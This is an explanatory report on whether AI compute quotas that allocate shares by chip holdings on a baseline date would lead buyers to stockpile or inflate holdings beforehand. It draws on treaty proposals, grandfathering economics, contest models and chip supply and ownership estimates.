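# Would AI quotas based on chip holdings set off a rush to buy chips first?

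## What is a quota based on chip holdings, and why does its date matter?

Most proposals for an international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit computing power, which large AI systems need. Governments that agreed on such a limit, called a *compute cap*, would have to decide how to divide the permitted computing power. One simple rule gives each state or firm a share in proportion to the AI chips it holds on a chosen day, the *baseline date*. Under this *holdings-based quota*, anyone who expects the rule has a reason to buy chips before the baseline date, or to declare more of them. It is uncertain how strong that reason would be in practice. No such quota is in force, so the evidence has to come from economic theory, the chip market and government caps on other goods.

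### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

An AI chip is a processor that quickly multiplies matrices (large tables of numbers), which is most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted treaty articles about such chips. One of them, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, distinguishes AI chips from others, such as smartphone chips, by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

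Chip capacity is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that cost roughly 30,000 dollars in 2025. Newer chips are faster, so counting chips is a poor measure of capacity. Analysts instead convert chips into *H100-equivalents*, counting a chip three times as fast as an H100 as three. Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster to work on one AI model together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the power draw of a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

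Two easily confused units recur in the proposals. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes total FLOP, the amount of calculation in a training run, from FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps half that. At that lower speed, a thousand H100s would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten thousand would need a little over two days.

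GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists four features that make hardware easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. A government can keep a physical chip from a user, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. A chip's capacity is easy to quantify. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A holdings-based quota depends most on quantifiability, because it requires a number for every party.

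### Limits on training, on holdings and on production

A treaty could restrict three different quantities, and a rush to buy makes sense for only some of them.

A training limit caps the FLOP that may go into any one model. The cap is the same for everyone, so there are no shares to allocate, and buying chips early does not raise it. A party with 100,000 H100s can do a hundred permitted runs at once, while a party with 1,000 can do one.

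A limit on holdings restricts how many H100-equivalents a party may own or run. Unless every party gets the same amount, someone has to decide how to divide the total, and dividing it by past holdings requires a baseline date. A limit on production restricts how many chips factories make. The new chips still have to be divided, and buyers have a separate reason to hurry because chips will be scarcer once the limit takes effect.

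Most written proposals limit training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the common pattern as a threshold of training compute above which regulation applies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise assumes a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI, which the signatories would raise in steps. The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 has "global compute cap" in its title, but it caps the size of a training run, initially at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a country could comply with it while owning any number of chips.

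MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is far more detailed. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the upper one. To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000) outside monitored facilities. Chips inside those facilities would continue to run existing models. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, another of MIRI's treaty articles, calls this kind of centralisation the only feasible option at present short of destroying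 the chips.

The figure of 16 limits where chips may be kept, not how many a country may hold, so a country with five million H100-equivalents in monitored halls complies just as well as one with fifty thousand. But if owners keep what they have and a treaty also caps new production, each owner in effect receives a quota equal to its holdings on the day the production cap begins. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found production caps in two, the MIRI draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. A buyer who expected either to be adopted would want to be holding chips when it took effect. Something close to a holdings-based quota could therefore arise without anyone having proposed one, though this is an inference from how the two rules work together.

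Four of the same eight proposals set numerical thresholds. They cap training runs at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, very roughly the speed of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. The comparison lists no rule for dividing a total among the parties, but it is a survey of enforcement methods and might omit such a rule.

Other proposals come closer to allocation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let states import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. This sets a condition for access but does not assign shares. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop working once they have used up a licensed budget of FLOP. An authority would renew the budget according to risk, legal status and compliance with safety rules, so past purchases would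 not affect renewal.

The nearest published scheme to a quota based on chip holdings covers companies rather than states. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose that a regulator give free, tradable *allowances*, which are permits for a fixed amount of use, to firms that run AI models for customers. A firm's allowances would equal the FLOP it uses, multiplied by a benchmark for energy per FLOP and by an adjustment factor. Because more use brings more allowances, the scheme creates the same kind of incentive as such a quota, though it measures use rather than chips held.

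*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes capping the share of each AI company's computing power that goes into making models more capable, for example at 15 per cent. A company with one million H100-equivalents could then use 150,000 for that research, and a company with two million could use 300,000. Here too the permitted amount grows with holdings. But the percentage applies to whatever the company has at the time, so there is no single cutoff date before which it would need to buy chips.

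None of these texts divides a compute cap in proportion to the chips each party held on a given date, so the holdings-based quota is only a candidate rule. No international cap is close, either. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. On 1 December, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still treated an international deal as something to negotiate, with the MIRI draft as one of two models for it.

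### The case for grandfathering

The rule is worth taking seriously because negotiators who have to divide a cap often start from what people already have. *Grandfathering* means giving out rights for free in proportion to past use or holdings. Bornstein and Bedi write it as A = γ × H, where A is the number of allowances a firm receives, H is its emissions in the baseline period, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a firm that emitted 1,000 tonnes gets 900 allowances. If H is the number of chips a firm holds instead of its emissions, the formula describes a holdings-based quota.

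The main attraction of grandfathering is political. A cap would achieve little without the parties that hold the most chips, and they have the most to lose from one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. If the two countries capped their joint capacity at its present level and split it equally, the United States would have to switch off four ninths of its chips, whereas under grandfathering it would switch off none.

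Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and a nine-to-one quota would do that. So the familiar claim that grandfathering wins consent holds only for incumbents. Grandfathering seems more plausible as a rule among the firms of one country or among allies, or as the opening bid of whoever is ahead.

Grandfathering also causes the least disruption when it begins. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn some of them away, while a small one would have allowances to spare. They also want allowances to be free, because firms that had to pay for them might move to countries without a cap.

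Finally, the rule needs little new data. Its formula has one input for each party, while Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme needs a measure of output, an agreed efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor, and the parties could dispute each of these. Even that one input may be hard to get for chips, because owners can hide or misreport them.

This simplicity has drawbacks. Bornstein and Bedi cite research in which grandfathering did less than other methods to encourage investment in efficient technology. And because quotas depend only on past size, a party that can still grow before the cutoff date has a strong reason to do so.

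### What the baseline decides

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, hold 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power, where a unit might be 100,000 H100-equivalents. They agree on a combined cap of 100 units, divided in proportion to each party's holdings on a baseline date. If that date is today, each party's quota equals what it already has.

If B buys 30 more units before the count, holdings become 60, 60 and 10, a total of 130. A and B each get 60/130 of the cap, about 46 units, and C gets about 8. B gains about 16 units of quota, 14 from A and 2 from C, although A and C hold as many chips as before.

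However, B has paid for 30 units to get those 16. The three parties now own 130 units but may run only 100, so 30 units sit idle, the same number B bought. About 14 of these are at A, 14 at B and 2 at C. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on the price of chips, the value of a unit of quota, and how A and C respond.

In this version the negotiators had fixed the size of the cap beforehand, and the baseline decided only the shares. The baseline can also decide the size of the cap if, for example, the parties agree to freeze computing power at its level on the baseline date. The same purchase then raises the cap to 130. B can use all 30 new units, and A and C lose nothing.

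| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings before B's purchase | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Quota if the count comes first | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Holdings after B buys 30 units | 60 | 60 | 10 | 130 |
| Quota if the cap stays at 100 | 46 | 46 | 8 | 100 |
| Quota if the cap equals total holdings | 60 | 60 | 10 | 130 |

In the frozen-total version, B gets more for its money and meets less resistance. With the cap fixed at 100, A and C lose quota and have good reason to object. When the cap grows with the holdings, no party loses quota, but the cap does less of what it was meant to do.

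The date would matter even if nobody tried to game the count. Suppose C is building fast, with no quota in mind, and will hold 30 units a year from now, while A's and B's holdings stay the same. C would get a tenth of the cap if chips were counted today and a quarter if they were counted next year. Those who build late will therefore want a late date, and those who build early will want an early one. Finke expects a ceiling to rise in stages. If a compute cap did the same and each stage brought a fresh count, there would be a new date to prepare for at every stage.

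### Two reasons to buy early

B bought its 30 units to raise the figure that decides its quota. This is *baseline inflation*, which can also be done through generous reporting, without buying any chips. A buyer might also order early because it expects chips to be scarce or restricted later, whatever the effect on its quota, which is *stockpiling for use*. The two can look identical from outside because both can make orders jump in the months before a limit.

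One way to distinguish stockpiling from buying chips to inflate a quota is to ask whether the purchase would still make sense if the quotas were already settled. A stockpiler would still buy, provided that the rules let it run the chips or keep them as replacements, while a buyer trying to inflate its quota would cancel. That buyer needs capacity that counts on the date holdings are measured, not capacity that works well for years, so it might prefer old chips, or rented ones if the rules let them count.

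Moving the baseline back to a date that has already passed removes the reward for buying chips to inflate it, but does nothing about the fear of scarcity that leads buyers to stockpile. Some limits create only that fear. For instance, the country caps on AI chips that the United States announced in January 2025 did not give a country a larger cap for having bought more beforehand, so a rush ahead of them would be evidence of stockpiling, not of baseline inflation.

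## When does it pay to buy chips before the baseline date?

In the three-party example, B gained about 16 units of quota by buying 30 extra units of computing power. Simple algebra gives a test for whether such an early purchase pays. The test is purely theoretical, and its dollar figures are round numbers for illustration, not market estimates.

### The gain from one more chip

Let K be the compute cap, H the total holdings of all parties, and h the holdings of one buyer, all in H100-equivalents. Under a holdings-based quota the buyer receives K × h/H. An extra chip adds one to h, but it also adds one to H. If the cap is fixed and nobody else buys, differentiating K × h/H with respect to h gives

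gain in quota per extra chip = (K/H) × (1 − s),

where s = h/H is the buyer's share of all chips. K/H is the quota attached to each chip. The factor (1 − s) appears because every new chip dilutes the claims of the existing ones, and a buyer that owns a fifth of the chips bears a fifth of the dilution.

The formula is exact only for a small purchase. B started with 30 per cent of the chips, so its first extra unit brought 0.7 units of quota. By the thirtieth unit, B's share had risen to 46 per cent and total holdings to 130, so that unit brought only about 0.41. The average was 0.54, so the 30 units together brought B about 16 units of quota.

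If the cap grows with total holdings, the dilution disappears. Suppose the parties set K at a fraction k of whatever total they count. The buyer's quota is then k × h, and each extra chip adds k units to it, however many chips the buyer already has.

An early purchase pays when the expected value of the extra quota exceeds the net cost of the chip:

p × v × (K/H) × (1 − s) > c.

Here p is the probability that the quota comes into force with that baseline date, v is the value of one unit of quota, and c is the chip's cost less what it earns in use or resale. If the cap grows with holdings, k replaces (K/H) × (1 − s).

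Suppose a buyer holds a fifth of all chips (s = 0.2) and sees a one-in-ten chance of a quota (p = 0.1). A unit of quota would be worth $100,000, and the cap equals present holdings, so K/H = 1. The expected gain is 0.1 × $100,000 × 1 × 0.8, or $8,000 per chip. If the chip costs $30,000, earns $10,000 before the count and resells for $14,000 afterwards, the net cost c is $6,000 and the purchase pays. The buyer would break even at a quota probability of 7.5 per cent. If the chip sat idle and had no resale value, c would be the full $30,000 and the break-even probability would be 37.5 per cent.

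For many chips c is negative, because they earn more than they cost, and a firm would buy them even without the prospect of a quota. The condition matters for chips beyond those. A firm that can buy as many chips as it likes will already have bought until the next one roughly breaks even, so c is close to zero for the first extra chip and even a very small p is enough to justify buying it. How many more the firm buys depends on how quickly c rises to $8,000 as it adds chips. If chips are so scarce that the firm cannot get all the chips it would ordinarily buy, the incentive mostly raises the price it will bid for them.

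### Why large holders gain less

Under a fixed cap, the reward per chip shrinks as the buyer's share grows. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before for everything else (p = 0.1, v = $100,000, and K/H or k equal to 1).

| Buyer's share of all chips | Expected gain per chip, fixed cap | Expected gain per chip, cap grows with holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9,800 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $8,000 | $10,000 |
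| 50% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The last row is close to the American position in a two-country deal with China, given the nine-to-one lead that Parrack reports. The United States would gain $1,000 from an extra chip, and China would gain $9,000. Any quota China gained would also come out of the American share. The leader therefore has little reason to join a race, but a strong reason to stop one by insisting on an early date or a fixed total.

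That reasoning treats the United States as a single buyer. If Washington divided its quota among American firms in proportion to their chips, each firm would receive K/H for every chip it held, and its gain would depend on its own share of the world's chips, which is much smaller than the country's. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. With at least five such developers, their average share is below a tenth, and the expected gain is above $9,000 per chip. Some of them rent their chips, so shares based on ownership would differ. Still, firms could have a strong incentive to buy early even if their country has almost none.

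### What a unit of quota is worth

The value v is what a party would pay for the right to run one more H100-equivalent, after accounting for the cost of electricity and hardware. If the cap is high enough that nobody has to switch off any chips, v is zero and the quota creates no reason to buy early.

The $100,000 in the example is the value of a permanent right that brings in $10,000 a year, at a discount rate of 10 per cent. A right that lasted five years would be worth about $38,000. If the right were permanent but its yearly value fell by 30 per cent a year because computing got cheaper, it would be worth $25,000, and the expected gain per chip would drop from $8,000 to $2,000. A regime that recounted chips every few years would therefore offer a smaller gain at each count, but more often.

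If the parties capped computing power at half of present holdings, K/H would fall to 0.5 and each chip would bring half as much quota, but each unit of quota would be scarcer and worth more. The same happens if the cap stays fixed while total holdings grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If negotiators fixed K at today's total and counted chips after another such year, K/H would be about 0.38 and the gain in the example would be about $3,100, unless v had risen to compensate.

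Better algorithms also have an ambiguous effect. They let a developer get the same model from fewer chips, which reduces the need for quota, but they also get more work out of each permitted chip. Suppose a permitted chip does work that sells for $20,000 a year, and a new algorithm doubles the amount of work it does. If the price of that work falls by 30 per cent as more of it reaches the market, the chip earns $28,000 a year and v rises. If the price falls by 60 per cent, the chip earns $16,000 and v falls.

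Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just more computing power (Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A party that wants quota to train a leading model may therefore need less than one would expect from the industry's chip orders. However, McCandlish added that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research.

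One reason is that researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling the computing power alone speeds up progress by about 37 per cent. If AI systems multiplied the research labour by ten, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, and an extra chip would also add about 3.5 times as much. On this model, automating research makes quota more valuable to the firms that do it. The exponents are assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

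Other limits that governments or firms adopt alongside the cap would also change v. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. A developer already at such a limit could use more quota for later training or to serve customers, but not to build a better base model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep improving their algorithms under such a limit and build up unused gains. Quota would be worth more to a company that expected the limit to loosen, since it could then apply those gains to every chip it was allowed to run.

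Finally, the incentive to buy early depends on whether holders may trade their quotas. If they may not, v is what the extra quota is worth to the buyer. A country with few AI firms and little electricity to spare would have no use for it and no reason to race. With trade, v is the market price for everyone. That country could buy chips just to sell the quota, and so could an investment fund, if the rules let funds hold any. Trade moves quota to those who value it most once the cap is in force, but it also gives more people a reason to buy chips before the count.

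### When everyone buys

The purchase condition assumes that other parties' holdings stay the same. If they all reason alike, the situation is a contest, and economists have a standard model for it, named after Gordon Tullock. Each of n identical players spends some amount x on the race and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of total spending X. The prize V is the expected value of all the quotas, p × v × K. A player chooses x to maximise V × x/X − x. Setting the derivative to zero gives V × (X − x)/X² = 1. Since the players are identical, X = nx, and the equation becomes

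total spending X = V × (n − 1)/n.

Two players together spend half the expected value of the quotas, five spend 80 per cent and ten spend 90 per cent. With a cap of one million H100-equivalents and the earlier figures for p and v, that expected value, V, is $10 billion. Five players would each spend $1.6 billion for quotas with an expected value of $2 billion. Each would get the same fifth of the cap if none of them spent anything, but a player that held back alone would lose its share to the other four.

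This result overstates the likely waste because it assumes that every player starts with no chips, while the parties to a compute cap would already hold chips bought for other reasons. Those chips make the total H large before the race begins, which reduces the gain from buying another. Suppose five identical players already hold one million chips between them, the cap is also one million, and c is the same for every extra chip. They will buy until the gain from one more chip, p × v × (K/H) × 0.8, falls to c. The size of the race is therefore very sensitive to c. If c is $8,000 or more, nobody buys. At $6,000, total holdings rise by a third and the race costs $2 billion. At $4,000, holdings double and the race costs $4 billion, half the $8 billion in the textbook version.

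The race also changes how the cap is divided when players have different net costs. If two players both buy extra chips, the one with the lower net cost per chip ends up with the larger share. For example, if one loses $4,000 on each extra chip and the other loses $6,000, they end up with 60 and 40 per cent of the cap respectively. Cheap power or customers waiting for computing time lower a player's net cost.

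If the total cap grows with holdings, parties don't compete for shares of a fixed quota, and each buys chips until c reaches p × v × k. Any remaining restraint on buying comes from v, which falls as the total quota grows.

### Costello and Grainger's model

In the contest, the only loss is the money the players spend. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) also includes harm to everyone else. It studies firms that pollute or use up a natural resource, such as fish or groundwater, and expect a regulator to introduce tradable rights later.

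Their model has two periods. In period 0 there are no rules, and each firm chooses its emissions e₀. In period 1, with probability ω, the regulator sets the socially best cap, gives out free rights and lets firms trade them at a price τ*. The free rights that a firm receives are worth

A(e₀) = F + θ × e₀,

where F is a lump sum and θ is the reward for each unit of past emissions. Grandfathering means that F is zero and θ is positive. An equal share for every firm means that θ is zero and F is positive. In an auction both are zero, and firms pay for all their rights.

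Costello and Grainger solve the model backwards. Once the market exists, every firm emits until one more unit would add only τ* to its profit. This holds however many free rights the firm has, because it can't sell a right that it uses. How the regulator gives out the rights therefore affects which firms get richer but not how much they emit. This is the usual reading of the economist Ronald Coase, and it is why many economists have treated the initial allocation as purely a matter of fairness.

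Period 0 is different. A firm that expects the market adds up its present profit and the discounted, probability-weighted value of its future rights. With a discount factor δ, its best choice satisfies

marginal profit in period 0 = −δ × ω × θ.

A firm that expects no market increases its emissions until one more unit would add nothing to profit. A firm that expects grandfathering continues until the last unit loses it δωθ. This is equivalent to the purchase condition, with the loss on the last unit corresponding to c, δω to the probability (discounted for delay), and θ to the value of the quota that one more unit brings. The dilution term is missing because each firm treats θ as given. That assumption is reasonable for one fishing vessel among thousands, but much less so for the United States or a large cloud company.

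Expecting a cap can therefore make things worse than having no regulation at all. Unregulated firms already emit too much, because each ignores the damage it does to other firms and to the public. Grandfathering gives them a reason to emit even more. If the damage accumulates, as with a shrinking fish stock, the regulator also starts from a worse position when the market opens.

To see how large the effect could be, Costello and Grainger simulated a market for fishing rights on the high seas, where no such market exists. They used satellite tracking data on 4,898 vessels in 2018, treated each vessel as a firm, and inferred the productivity at which its estimated catch would have maximized its profit. They set the price of fish at $1,500 a tonne and the stock at 32 million tonnes, and assumed that neither regulation nor the expectation of it had affected the 2018 catch. They then simulated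 how much each firm would fish if it expected to receive rights in proportion to its catch.

| Before the market opens | No regulation expected | Grandfathering expected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stock (million tonnes) | 32 | 18 | −45% |
| Yearly catch (million tonnes) | 4.8 | 3.4 | −28% |
| Welfare, measured as yearly profit ($ billion) | 3.6 | 1.8 | −50% |

The catch falls even though each firm tries to catch more. A reward of $500 a tonne, worth $450 after a 10 per cent discount, makes a firm fish as though the price were $1,950 a tonne instead of $1,500. At any given stock, it therefore catches 30 per cent more. The stock then shrinks by almost half, so the same effort brings in fewer fish.

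The size of these losses depends heavily on the assumption that every firm is sure the market will come (ω = 1). If the chance were one in ten, the reward would act like an extra $45 a tonne, not $450. Using that figure in the same formulas, and leaving aside the entry of new firms, lowers the fish stock by only about 4 per cent. The direction of the effect is the same at any probability above zero, but the halving of welfare was calculated for a cap that every firm is certain will come.

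The comparison also covers only the years before the market begins. In a longer version of the simulation, firms anticipate the market for 20 years and then fish under it for 30. The fish stock recovers to about 46 million tonnes, above its level without regulation, but recovery takes much longer if firms expected grandfathering. So the model shows that waiting for a grandfathered cap can do harm, especially if the wait is long, but not that such a cap is worse than no cap over the long run.

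No later version has changed these numbers much. In a seminar abstract, Costello and Grainger used 4,039 vessels and reported the same losses in welfare and stocks. As of March 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research listed no journal publication for their working paper. The simulation models a hypothetical race among real vessels. Grainger named measuring actual anticipation effects as a next goal in a University of Wisconsin–Madison account of the research.

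### When a race can do some good

An older model gives a less gloomy result. *Strategic Behaviour of Polluters During the Transition from Standard-Setting to Permits Trading* (Laplante, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas, 1997) models two firms that dominate a market and expect a switch to tradable, grandfathered permits. Until the switch, regulation limits each firm's emissions per unit of output. Neither firm wants to emit less than the limit allows, so each can raise the total emissions that determine its permits only by producing more.

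When there are only two sellers, each normally limits output to keep the price up, so consumers get less of the product than would be best for society. A race for permits partly undoes this by raising output and lowering the price. Consumers gain more than the firms lose, so society is better off overall unless the extra pollution does more damage than that net gain.

The result also weakens if one firm is less efficient than the other. In a simple case where permits are a fixed fraction of past emissions, both firms raise output by the same amount, so the less efficient one gains market share. That raises the average cost of production and may cancel the benefit to consumers.

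The two papers reach different conclusions because they start from different problems. Costello and Grainger's fishery already has too much fishing, and they assume a constant price, so consumers gain nothing from a larger catch. The two-firm industry starts with too little output. In both papers, firms do more of whatever earns them rights.

AI chips resemble both cases. Nvidia's large margins on its chips suggest that buyers get fewer than they would in a competitive market, and extra purchases would bring more computing power into use. But anyone who wants a compute cap presumably thinks that rapid growth in computing power is dangerous. For them, extra chips are more like the extra fishing, and the hopeful result applies only if the danger before the cap takes effect is small.

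Laplante and colleagues also qualify the rule that large holders gain less. In their model, one firm can set the price of permits. That firm values an extra permit at more than the market price, because a larger stock makes it cheaper to push the price up and raise its rival's costs, so it inflates its baseline more than its rival does. A dominant holder in a market for compute quotas would face both effects. Under a fixed cap, a party with half of all chips gets about half as much quota from each new chip as a very small one does, so it would have to value a unit of quota about twice as much to have an equally strong reason to buy. Control over rivals' access to computing power might be worth that much to a leading company or state, but neither model provides a way to estimate its value.

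### How chips differ from fish and emissions

Betting on a compute quota costs less than betting on an emissions quota with the same chance of success, because chips are durable. A firm that burns extra coal to raise its baseline has only the quota afterwards, but a chip buyer can train models before the count, serve customers afterwards, or sell the chip. The buyer may recover most of the purchase price, so c can be a small part of it. If the quota never arrives, which happens nine times out of ten in the example, the buyer still has a working chip.

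The resale value, however, depends on the quota. If a fixed cap comes into force after a race, the parties will own more chips than they may run, and the surplus will be worth little unless they can sell it to someone outside the agreement. Suppose the chip in the first example resells for $14,000 without a quota and $2,000 with one. With a one-in-ten chance of a quota, the expected resale value falls to $12,800 and c rises from $6,000 to $7,200, still just below the $8,000 gain. With a one-in-two chance, c would be $12,000, but the expected gain would be $40,000. On these figures, a more likely quota raises the expected gain from holding chips much faster than it raises c.

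A race for chips also does different damage from a race for fish. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone, including the firms that raced, and that shrinking stock causes the large losses in Costello and Grainger's simulation. Buying chips depletes nothing comparable. The losses are idle hardware, higher prices for other buyers while the race lasts and, if the cap grows with holdings, a weaker cap. A large idle stock also puts the limit at risk, because a party that decided to break the agreement could switch its spare chips on. The simulation's 50 per cent welfare loss therefore can't be applied to computing power, but the same stopping rule applies, so a firm keeps buying until the loss on the last chip equals the expected value of the quota it brings.

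Because chips lose resale value over time, the cheapest way to buy them solely to raise a quota is to wait until just before the baseline date. Suppose a $30,000 chip loses 30 per cent of its value a year. A buyer who gets it a year before the count loses $9,000 by then and has to earn that back by using the chip, while one who buys a month before loses only about $900. Waiting would not work if the quota depended on average holdings over a long baseline period, just as it does not work for a fishing firm or power plant when the regulator adds up several years of catch or emissions. With a single counting day, purchases would bunch into the last weeks, provided that buyers knew the date and sellers could deliver in time.

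## How far could chip buyers speed up, and have they rushed before?

Sellers could meet only part of a sudden rush for AI chips, because their factories have little spare capacity and take years to expand. A buyer trying to raise its quota would mostly bid against other buyers for chips the factories were going to make anyway. Outbidding them can still be worthwhile under a fixed cap, because a chip that goes to one party instead of another changes both parties' shares. Chip buyers have rushed to buy before earlier restrictions when they had warning, but they wanted to use the chips, not to enlarge a quota.

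### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled within a year, so the companies sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s in 2025.

Production kept growing in 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, the five largest chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, two thirds of them from Nvidia and about a fifth from Google, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If shipments kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would total about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026,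 more than in all earlier years combined.

| Year | H100-equivalents sold during the year | Total sold by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 7 million |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 million | 53 million |

The projection fits the 2.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply a larger total. More than 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, which Liang puts at roughly 27 per cent of the computing power in use. That would make the world total about 44 million, compared with about 33 million in the projection for the same month. Some of those data centres were still under construction, which could explain the gap.

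Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also count chips that have been sold but not yet installed. If installation takes one or two quarters, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

Much of the growth in computing power comes from faster chips rather than more chips. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) puts growth in shipments of AI servers, the machines that house the chips, at only about 30 per cent for 2026. Between the second and third quarters of that year, the American company Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, by about 65 per cent. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer TPUs are more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a baseline date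 had been approaching, an outside observer could easily have mistaken that jump for a rush.

### Who holds them

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's chips by number, but many of them are weaker models, partly because of American export controls.

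China's share also depends on what counts as holding a chip. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the 20 million. With a cap of 20 million, China's quota could therefore be about 1 million or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the definition, even if China bought no more chips.

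Ownership is concentrated among companies too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter.

The best-known AI developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both owned very little hardware. If quotas went to chip owners, the quota for rented chips would go to the cloud companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to buy chips before the count, not rent more, to increase their own quotas. Both were already interested in buying chips for other reasons, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Such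 a purchase just before a baseline date would look like an attempt to inflate the baseline even if the quota did not influence the decision.

### What limits a sudden increase

The supply of usable AI chips can grow only as fast as the slowest step in making and installing them. TSMC fabricates the processor and joins it to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron in a step called advanced packaging. The buyer then needs a data centre with enough electricity to run the chips.

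Memory was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Adding a memory plant takes a year and a half or more. SK Hynix began building one in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2024 and planned to finish it in November 2025, but would then still need time to increase production.

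TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new fabrication plant takes two to three years to build, so the company's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to its output that year and only a little in 2027. Packaging is quicker to expand because the equipment can go into an existing building. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan in August 2024 and aimed to start packaging chips there about a year later.

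A new chip order takes months to fill, even on existing production lines. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, says it takes up to 26 weeks to fabricate, package and test an advanced chip. Installation then takes from a few weeks to about three months, based on what the cloud company CoreWeave reported in 2025.

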